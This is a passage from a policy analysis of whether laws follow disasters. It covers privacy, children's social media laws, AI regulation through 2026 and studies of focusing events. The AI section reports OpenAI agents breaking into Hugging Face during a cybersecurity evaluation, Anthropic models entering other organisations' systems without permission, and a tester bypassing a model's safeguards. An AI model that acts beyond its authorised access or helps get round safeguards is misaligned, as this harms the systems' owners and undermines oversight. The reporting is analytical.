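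The scandal helped Mactaggart a good deal. Facebook stopped funding the campaign against his initiative in April 2018, and he submitted more than 600,000 signatures the next month. He then offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28, the last day for removing a measure from the ballot. Technology companies disliked the bill but feared the initiative more, partly because it would have been very hard for legislators to amend once voters approved it. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously on June 28, and the governor signed it that day.

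The ballot deadline was the main difference between California and Congress. Both faced the same scandal and public anger, but members of Congress faced no consequences for doing nothing, while inaction by California's legislators would have let voters choose a stricter law in November. California's law has lasted, and voters strengthened it in 2020.

### Children and social media

The 1998 law on children's privacy also proved hard to change. Its sponsors had considered protecting children up to 16, but settled on those under 13 after objections from companies and civil liberties groups. Social networks later adopted 13 as their minimum age and mostly enforced it by asking users for a date of birth. No government seriously challenged that arrangement until the networks had hundreds of millions of young users, so children's safety is a good test of whether late regulation is possible.

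Britain legislated more slowly. The government published a strategy on internet safety in October 2017 and promised a law in May 2018. In January 2019 the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had killed herself after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide online, began to speak publicly about her death. The government published detailed proposals that April, which became the Online Safety Act more than four years later, in October 2023. Ministers changed several times, and in 2022 they dropped a plan to regulate legal but harmful material for adults after critics called it censorship.

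The Act requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and to protect children from material such as pornography and content that encourages suicide. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, almost eight years after the first strategy. Molly Russell's death gave campaigners a case that the public could easily understand, but the government had already decided to legislate.

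Australia moved much faster. In 2024 the premier of South Australia asked a former chief justice, Robert French, to work out how a minimum age for social media might operate, and French's report in September included a draft bill. Newspapers were campaigning for an age limit, as were parents whose children had died after bullying or exploitation online. The federal government introduced its own bill on November 21, and Parliament passed it about a week later with support from both main parties. This policy window opened after years of growing worry about teenagers' mental health rather than after a single disaster, although researchers still disagreed about how much of the problem social media caused.

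Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026 the companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, which means many children must have had more than one account. The total does not measure how many children opened new accounts under a false age.

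Other governments followed within months. France's National Assembly and Britain's House of Lords both voted for minimum ages in January 2026. In March Indonesia began restricting under-16s' accounts on platforms it considered high-risk, and a Brazilian law took effect requiring platforms to link under-16s' accounts to a parent's. Legislating was much easier for these governments than it had been for Australia, because they were copying an existing law and could watch how companies responded to it.

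The US Congress has moved more cautiously. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) described an agreement between leading House members in June. In September a House subcommittee approved a bill only after replacing a ban on children's social media accounts with a parental consent requirement, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). Several states have passed age limits or consent rules, but federal courts have blocked some of them on free speech grounds.

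Late regulation is possible, at least on paper. Regulating social media is easier than removing asbestos from buildings, because a few large companies control most accounts and can change their software for a whole country within months. Users' habits and the companies' dependence on advertising are harder to change, and a law can pass without affecting either much. Australia's Act requires an independent review within two years of the age limit taking effect, so the first official assessment is due by December 2027.

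## Artificial intelligence, 2021–2026

Governments began writing rules for artificial intelligence much sooner than they had for social media. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models, but Congress has not. President Trump cancelled the first federal rules, but he has restricted some models without a law from Congress on them.

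### The EU AI Act

The Commission's draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and put safety duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. No disaster prompted the draft. It had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which can write a poem or a computer program and so do not fit a list of uses.

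EU governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI models before ChatGPT came out, but its success made them the main point of dispute in negotiations over the AI Act. The European Parliament added duties for their developers in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, partly to protect their own start-ups, and negotiators reached a deal in December. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Although nobody had died, ChatGPT affected the AI Act much as the elixir deaths affected the 1938 drug law, by leading legislators to add an important part to a bill already in progress.

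In November 2025, along with its plan to loosen the GDPR, the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's duties. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes them as the first formal amendments to the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that companies needed more time partly because officials were still developing many of the technical standards.

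| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans added |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market, otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
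| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The longest delays apply to the core of the 2021 draft. The rules for hiring and policing software will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, if the date doesn't change again. The duties that negotiators added for general-purpose models already apply, and the amendments gave the EU's AI Office more power over their developers. The amendments also added a reactive rule, a ban on using AI to make sexual images of children or of identifiable people without their consent. In January, users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of such images of real people.

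### Biden's order and California's first bill

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. According to the law firm Linklaters, it imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Like Project Impact, the disaster-preparedness programme that ended in 2001, the order had no mandate from Congress to protect it. Biden had asked Congress to follow it with legislation. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards over three years, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that little came of the proposal.

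California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

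Newsom had a point about the threshold. By early 2025 Anthropic had trained a leading model, Claude 3.7, with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, for a few tens of millions of dollars. As training methods become more efficient, increasingly capable models can fall below the threshold. An early version of SB 1047 would have covered them, because it included any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause in the summer of 2024 under political pressure.

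### Three state laws

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their work became the report by Bommasani and colleagues that also discusses the Morris worm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53, a narrower bill focused on disclosure. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| Bill | What it asks of the largest developers | Status in December 2026 |
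|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, means of shutting a model down, yearly outside audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
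| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

All three laws are proactive about the disasters their sponsors had in mind. SB 53, for example, covers the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and no advanced model was known to have caused such harm. Illinois came closest to reacting to an event, because its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of an alarming security incident. But the legislature normally finishes its work by the end of May, so it had almost certainly settled the text before the incident.

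SB 53 probably passed because its sponsor already had a draft from an earlier, defeated bill and had dropped the parts that companies disliked most. Anthropic endorsed it. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law cost them little, as the aerosol ban had cost most American manufacturers little in 1978. The law also keeps the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains covered, but duties that apply only to models above it could miss some of the most capable new ones.

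The federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order intended to curb state regulation, but a president cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Illinois then went further than New York or California by requiring the audits that California had dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require them.

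### Federal control without a new law

The Trump administration changed course in 2026 because Anthropic revealed in April that a new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and agencies so that they could repair their systems first. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, credits the announcement with triggering the executive order that Trump signed on June 2.

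The order set up a voluntary scheme in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. The government had reportedly planned on 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Newsday reported that Trump had earlier postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but the law firm Skadden told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the order could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

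Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The order probably rested on export law, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). That law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and the department can impose a licence requirement by letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

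The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The Pentagon was separately fighting Anthropic in court, so the order looked to some like retaliation. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported.

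OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 only to a small group, at the government's request, and received clearance for a general release in July. The government finished the details of its voluntary scheme in August but did not publish them. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the scheme covered. He also described the arrangement as licensing in all but name in an analysis for the Center for American Progress. That description fits the events of June and July, although two cases are a small sample.

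The technical window for controlling models that a company runs on its own computers was still wide open in 2026, as the export order showed when Anthropic withdrew two of them in an evening. A government could not do the same with a model that people had already downloaded. The department's legal power to issue the order is much less certain. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. Unlike the FAA when it grounded the 737 MAX, the department was acting under a law not written for the product, and it published no standard for Anthropic to meet.

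### The July 2026 incident as a focusing event

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company called the incident a "warning shot".

The break-in fits parts of Birkland's definition well, because it was sudden and rare and revealed the possibility of much worse harm. But it damaged only one technology company, and nobody was hurt. It was also one of several incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident. If policy windows open as experience of the same failure accumulates, the series mattered more than any one case.

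The political response peaked in September, about two months after the break-in, when Congress had returned from its August recess. In the week of September 7, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. House Democrats met privately about AI on September 15, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing with experts for the next day. Several news outlets ran stories on AI legislation that week, including *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), in which Gold expected a Senate bill within days. These stories give only a rough idea of the coverage, unlike the count DeLeo and colleagues made for COVID-19.

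Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for more government oversight. Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that this should have ended the debate, because industries do not typically lobby for their own regulation. But some do, as American aviation companies did in the 1920s because they hoped federal licences would win passengers' trust. AI companies' motive may have been closer to that of DuPont, which preferred a treaty that also bound its competitors. The Axios columnist VandeHei (2026) wrote in *It's not too late* that most large AI companies would accept a regulator with the power to shut models down if it covered all their rivals. The leaders' warnings may still have been sincere.

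On September 14, Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". On September 29, he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Developers promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. Under one clause, models should not hack into systems, evidently a response to the summer's incidents. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. An executive order issued the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

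The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place a month after that, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors had no deadline for finishing.

Voters were worried too. In September VandeHei described a "growing public cry for attention and action". Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a later poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Most of this concern cannot be attributed to the break-in, since the Pew Research Center had found about half of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2025.

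California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit, Hawley's investigation and the accord's clause on hacking are the responses that clearly resulted from the incidents. The break-in helped draw attention to AI safety, but by December no legislature was known to have passed a law because of it.

### What Congress had done by December

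By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some of them meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Hawley had a safety bill, John Kennedy of Louisiana planned one requiring a "kill switch", and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

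Congress stalled partly because the two parties' leaders disagreed about whether to act. Trump opposed new rules, and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to him. The midterm elections were also approaching, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, Semafor, 2026) described the window to act before them as "essentially shut". Members who wanted to act also disagreed on a remedy (Nix, 2026, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

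Congress had already acted on a visible AI harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it has little to do with the safety of advanced models.

By early December, three proposals on advanced models stood out. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Notable features |
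|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability when models harm third parties by unintended actions |

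Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Maloy. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. This may also lose the bills votes. In 2016 chemical companies accepted a stricter federal law on toxic substances in exchange for limits on state regulation, and these bills include no similar trade for AI companies.

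None of the three bills had become law by December 2026. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027. The new Congress gives them an opportunity because Democrats, who have pressed harder for AI rules, will take control. Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes.

### Did the window open too early?

Some supporters of AI safety rules think the first attempts came at the wrong time. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that ChatGPT opened a policy window in late 2022, before AI had most of the dangerous abilities campaigners feared. Campaigners therefore had to ask for rules about models that did not yet exist, such as ones that could help with a large cyberattack or escape their users' control.

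Leicht thought this had two drawbacks. Campaigners had to describe vivid dangers to get attention, and they lost credibility when early evidence suggested that AI gave only limited help in making biological weapons. Rules against future risks also impose burdens immediately, while nobody notices the benefit. Companies and researchers who disliked SB 1047 organised against it, and Leicht expected them to be better prepared next time. He would have used the first window mainly to build and protect expert bodies such as the government's AI Safety Institute, whose advice would carry weight once the dangers were easier to see. He conceded that his argument would be weaker if AI became dangerous suddenly, with no smaller incidents beforehand.

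The opposing view is that rules do the most good before a technology becomes established. Bommasani and colleagues supported this view with the example of the internet's early security flaws. In September 2026, VandeHei urged the government to write plans for AI problems before it needed them. Baird, who had advised Biden's commerce secretary, wanted independent reviewers inside AI companies right away. She also wanted a commission to report within six months so that the new Congress could legislate in the spring.

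Events since 2024 support parts of both arguments. As Leicht predicted, smaller incidents happened and drew attention. The institute he wanted to protect survived Trump's return under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the SAFE AI Act would give it real power. SB 1047 shows how hard it was to write detailed rules in advance. The bill required developers to assess a model before using or releasing it, but exempted use in evaluating the model, and the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

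But the early campaign was less wasteful than Leicht feared. Despite the opposition he had warned about, SB 53 grew out of the defeated bill within a year and gave New York and Illinois a model to build on. The dangers also developed faster than laws usually do. When Leicht wrote in December 2024, agents getting out of a test were hypothetical, but nineteen months later it had happened. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take about that long to come into force after Congress passed it.

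## How often rules follow disasters: studies of many events

Some researchers expect governments to agree on AI rules only after something much worse than the Hugging Face break-in. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, supports this view with historical examples. It claims that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a serious failure. Its examples include the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, which led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter capital rules for banks.

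Wilkinson and colleagues examine three crises in detail. Only the financial crisis produced a strong international regime, mostly through new powers for existing bodies such as central banks and the G20. WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, led to reforms in Britain but, by the researchers' own account, to very little international governance. COVID-19 left few lasting arrangements, if any, for handling similar threats. The researchers acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and their main advice is to prepare draft treaties and expert bodies in advance.

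### What a fair count would include

To show that rules rarely come from foresight, a researcher has to compare how often they appear after a crisis with how often they appear without one. Wilkinson and colleagues included a crisis that led to little regulation, which is better than studying only crises that led to a lot, but they studied no periods without a crisis. Many popular histories make the worse mistake of selecting on the outcome, by starting with a famous law and looking back for the disaster that caused it.

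A full count would cover four kinds of case:

| | A rule followed | No rule followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | San Francisco earthquake, 1906 |
| **No disaster** | REACH, the EU chemicals law, 2006 | Most technologies in most years |

Hardly anyone writes about the bottom right-hand corner, although it probably holds the most cases, and leaving it out can be very misleading. Suppose a country passes 20 chemical safety laws in fifty years, and 16 of them come within two years of a serious accident. If the country has a serious accident nearly every year, almost any law would come soon after one, so the timing is little evidence that accidents drive the laws.

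The word "alone" also makes the claim hard to test, since nearly every regime was partly a response to some earlier harm. The Vienna Convention on ozone came before the announcement of the ozone hole, but after a decade of warnings about CFCs. The paper itself cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases as an example of good preparation. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments accepted the idea, and no sudden crisis forced those governments to do so.

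Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a disaster draws attention, whether that attention leads to a law, and whether the law is good. The evidence is strongest on the first.

### How long attention lasts

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (*Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*, 2007), the economist Matthew Kahn tracked how the American press and the House of Representatives responded to five disasters: Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez spill and Love Canal. Love Canal was a landfill in Niagara Falls, New York, where companies left more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in the 1940s and 1950s. Residents complained of cancers, miscarriages and birth defects in the 1970s, and the state's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978.

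Press coverage jumped after most of these events. In the three years from 1989, the *New York Times* ran about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills than expected from the amount of oil spilled. Public opinion could also move quickly. Support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 percent a month before the Three Mile Island accident to 46 percent a month after it.

Three years after each disaster, the newspaper had almost stopped covering it. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979–80, but only three times in 1987–88. Reformers with a bill ready had perhaps two years to use the publicity, about as long as Congress took to pass the reporting law after Bhopal.

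Kahn picked disasters that had become national sensations, so his figures cannot show how often disasters get noticed. He mentions the 1986 chemical spill near Basel as one that received relatively little coverage. European governments still tightened their plant-safety directive after that spill.

### How the House voted

To see whether disasters changed votes, Kahn used the scorecards of the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that selects important environmental votes each year and identifies the pro-environment side. His data cover 380 House votes from 1973 to 2002. Fifteen came soon after one of the five disasters and dealt with the same subject.

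He compared each member's disaster-related votes with the same member's other environmental votes that year. For example, if a congresswoman took the environmental side in 60 percent of her ordinary environmental votes in 1989, and the Exxon Valdez spill had moved her, she should have taken it more than 60 percent of the time on oil spills that year. On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on disaster-related votes. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss those votes, compared with a usual absence rate of 9.8 percent.

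Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists in Congress saw an opportunity and asked for more. Sponsors of disaster-related measures had taken the environmental side 72.7 percent of the time over their careers, compared with 56.9 percent for other sponsors. He could identify the sponsor for only 225 of the votes. In the years those votes cover, members were 3.3 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side after a disaster. Once he allowed for the sponsor's record, the gap shrank to 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on 15 disaster votes, and a sponsor's voting record is only a rough guide to how strict a bill is.

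The choice of votes matters even more. The League normally leaves out votes on which nearly everyone agrees, and 14 of the 15 disaster votes were on amendments. The House's votes on the oil-spill bill, on November 8 and 9, 1989, show what this leaves out:

| Proposal | Result | Among Kahn's 15? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove provisions on states' authority over cleanups | Failed, 151–270 | Yes |
| Stop federal law from overriding state oil-spill laws | Passed, 279–143 | No |
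| Make claimants choose between federal and state law | Failed, 169–251 | No |
| Bar states from setting higher liability limits | Failed, 171–252 | Yes |
| Lift the liability limits for ordinary negligence | Passed, 213–207 | Yes |
| Nearly the same proposal, the next day | Failed, 185–197 | Yes |
| Pass the bill | Passed, 375–5 | No |

The Exxon Valdez has one of the largest negative estimates in the study, even though the environmental side won three of the four votes in the sample. The estimate is negative because Kahn compares members' support with their other environmental votes that year. After fourteen years of deadlock, almost every member wanted an oil-spill law, and they disagreed mainly over how strict to make it. The study is therefore good evidence that a disaster does not win support for whatever reformers propose, but poor evidence that disasters make laws less likely.

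### Why some disasters moved votes

The five disasters had very different effects on voting. Members were 15.1 points more likely to take the environmental side on votes related to Love Canal, including the December 1980 vote of 274 to 94 for Superfund. They were 27 points less likely to do so after Chernobyl. Kahn also finds a positive effect for Bhopal, but it depends on one roll-call vote, which the environmental side won 212 to 211.

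The votes after Chernobyl concerned who should pay for an accident at an American nuclear plant and how strict the rules on evacuation plans should be. Opponents could argue that a Soviet reactor had little to do with either, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American plants, concluded that their designs already dealt with the causes of the accident. Kahn also compared a 1975 vote on nuclear companies' liability with a similar one in 1987. Among the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched to the industry's side and only five switched away from it, despite two major accidents in between.

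Campaign contributions seem to have mattered as well. A member who took none from companies was 5.7 points more likely to take the environmental side after a disaster. Each 10-point increase in the companies' share of a member's contributions lowered that likelihood by 7.5 points. Companies may give to members who already agree with them, and Kahn had contribution records for only 53 percent of members. Still, the pattern fits his finding that disasters pushed liberals and conservatives further apart.

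A study that counts only statutes would miss most of the response to Three Mile Island, which Birkland contrasts with the Exxon Valdez. After the nuclear accident, the House refused by 254 votes to 135 to pause new construction permits for six months. It also refused to hold up operating licences in states without approved evacuation plans. Reformers got little from Congress, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made large changes itself. It tightened rules on operator training and emergency planning, and it expanded a programme that stations at least two inspectors at every plant. The commission probably needed Congress less because it already had the legal power to act, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX.

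### Natural disasters across 85 countries

The largest test of whether disasters lead to better policy is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021), which covers 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazard events from 1970 to 2011. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues identified which of 85 countries had suffered more than usual in 2007–2011, measured by events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They then tested whether these countries went on to improve their policies more than the others.

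Nohrstedt and his colleagues found that countries hit unusually hard by disasters did not improve their risk reduction scores more than other countries, and on some measures they improved slightly less. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported higher scores in 2011–2015 than in 2007–2011. Income and type of hazard made little difference. Nohrstedt repeated this point in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021). Chile's losses were more than five times its usual level, and it reported the second-largest improvement of any country. Japan's losses were more than three times their usual level, mostly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, but it reported no change.

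The scores are somewhat suspect because governments rated themselves and nobody outside checked the ratings. Under a 2005 United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, they scored their progress on 22 activities from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to exaggerate, since no money depended on the result. A bigger problem may be that disasters change how officials judge their own work. If a bad flood shows that a warning system is worse than officials thought, they might honestly lower its score even while the government is improving the system.

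Timing could also hide an effect. If a country had a flood in 2008 and passed a law in 2009, its first score would already include the improvement. Most of the 10,976 events were also unlikely to change national policy. The database includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred, which is far below the scale of what Birkland would call a focusing event.

Technological accidents might have a stronger effect than natural disasters because people often blame them on a negligent company, and legislators can then put duties on one industry. Human error contributed to all five of the disasters Kahn studied. Flood and hurricane protection rarely gives legislators a single industry to regulate. Japan had both kinds of disaster in 2011. Its score for disaster policy did not change, but in 2012 it replaced its discredited nuclear regulator with a more independent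 one, which a study of general disaster policy would miss.

### What cities did

Local governments can often act without a national law. A later study by the same research group, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as flood defences and evacuation plans. Nearly half the measures dealt with a type of disaster that had recently struck the area.

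Overall, disasters explained little of what cities did, though recent disasters had more effect than older ones. The number of deaths generally made no difference. Economic damage did lead to more measures, but only in countries that were politically stable and appointed officials on merit. The researchers suggest that costly damage may mobilise powerful businesses, while victims' groups have less influence. Cities in regions with more disasters also took fewer measures against hazards they had not yet experienced, so a run of floods may leave a city less prepared for a heatwave.

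These results are suggestive at best for the rest of the world, because cities chose whether to report and only ten of the 549 were in low-income countries. The data also do not show when a city first adopted each measure, so some measures may be older than the disaster. According to PreventionWeb's *Assessing the myth of disaster risk reduction*, other research is split, with some studies finding that deadly disasters lead to better protection, especially when they expose flaws in existing policy, and others finding almost no effect.

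### Whether the law is any good

Love Canal moved more votes than any other disaster in Kahn's study, and the law that followed is a leading example of one that may have gone too far. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, list it as an example of a costly mistake. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein describe how this can reinforce itself. Someone hears neighbours worrying about toxic waste and assumes they know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each new expression of worry makes the danger seem more real, and campaigners can deliberately encourage the process.

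Kuran and Sunstein, quoted by Kahn, call the publicity about Love Canal "pivotal" to the passage of Superfund. By 1980, polls showed that 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. The waste had been in the ground for decades before residents, officials and reporters turned this slow harm into a sudden national event.

Experiments support part of the theory. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked people how much they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The answers did not change when the risk was ten times larger. Voters who react this way would demand the same law for a small danger as for a big one. But saying what one would pay in an experiment is very different from passing a statute, and Congress turned down several stricter proposals even when public alarm was high.

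Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, reply that such campaigns do more good than harm. They argue that it is rational to judge future dangers by past ones when better data are missing, and that public pressure gets Congress past party disputes and endless demands for more scientific proof. They count Superfund and the Oil Pollution Act among the successes. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns often bring neglected problems into the open, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often campaigns go wrong. Each side relies on a few chosen cases, which cannot settle that question.

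Superfund is hard to judge. The government had spent about $30 billion on some 1,500 sites by 2000, and a 2005 study that Kahn cites could not show that cleanups raised nearby house prices. Prices are an imperfect test, because buyers may not know about the health benefits or trust the cleanup. Publicity does not explain the programme's size very well, since the public database of toxic emissions that followed Bhopal cost the EPA only $6.6 million in 2004. According to Kahn, Superfund cost far more because there were so many abandoned sites and often no company left to hold responsible, so the government had to do much of the work itself.

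Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect officials from sudden public pressure through peer review, more cost-benefit analysis and a public database of risks. Another of their examples of a costly mistake was the reaction to the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, but that crash also helped bring about the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose work probably saved many lives. Their safeguards could have drawbacks too, since a court struck down most of the American asbestos ban because it required fuller cost-benefit analysis.

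## What successful early rules had in common

An early rule succeeded if the government adopted it before the harm was visible on any scale, the people it covered obeyed it, it lasted or officials revised it when the evidence changed, and it plausibly prevented harm at an acceptable cost. The last condition is the hardest to judge, because when nothing goes wrong afterwards, either the rule worked or there was little danger to begin with.

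The table lists eight early rules, followed by six later ones for comparison, beginning with the 1938 drug law.

| Rule | Trigger | Draft ready? | Trigger to law | Producers | Substitutes | Existing regulator | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Industry lobbying, then an airship crash | Yes | 8 months after the crash | Many small firms | Not needed | None | Extended by later laws |
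| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976 | Scientists' letter | No | 2 years | Few laboratories | Weakened bacteria | NIH, as funder | Relaxed as test results came in |
| US ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | Chemists' prediction | No | 4 years | Few | Yes | EPA | Overtaken by a full phase-out |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFC theory, then the ozone hole | Yes | 2 years after the hole | Few | For some uses | National agencies | Tightened repeatedly |
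| British 14-day embryo limit, 1990 | First IVF birth | Not until 1984 | 12 years | Few clinics and laboratories | Not needed | None | Unchanged |
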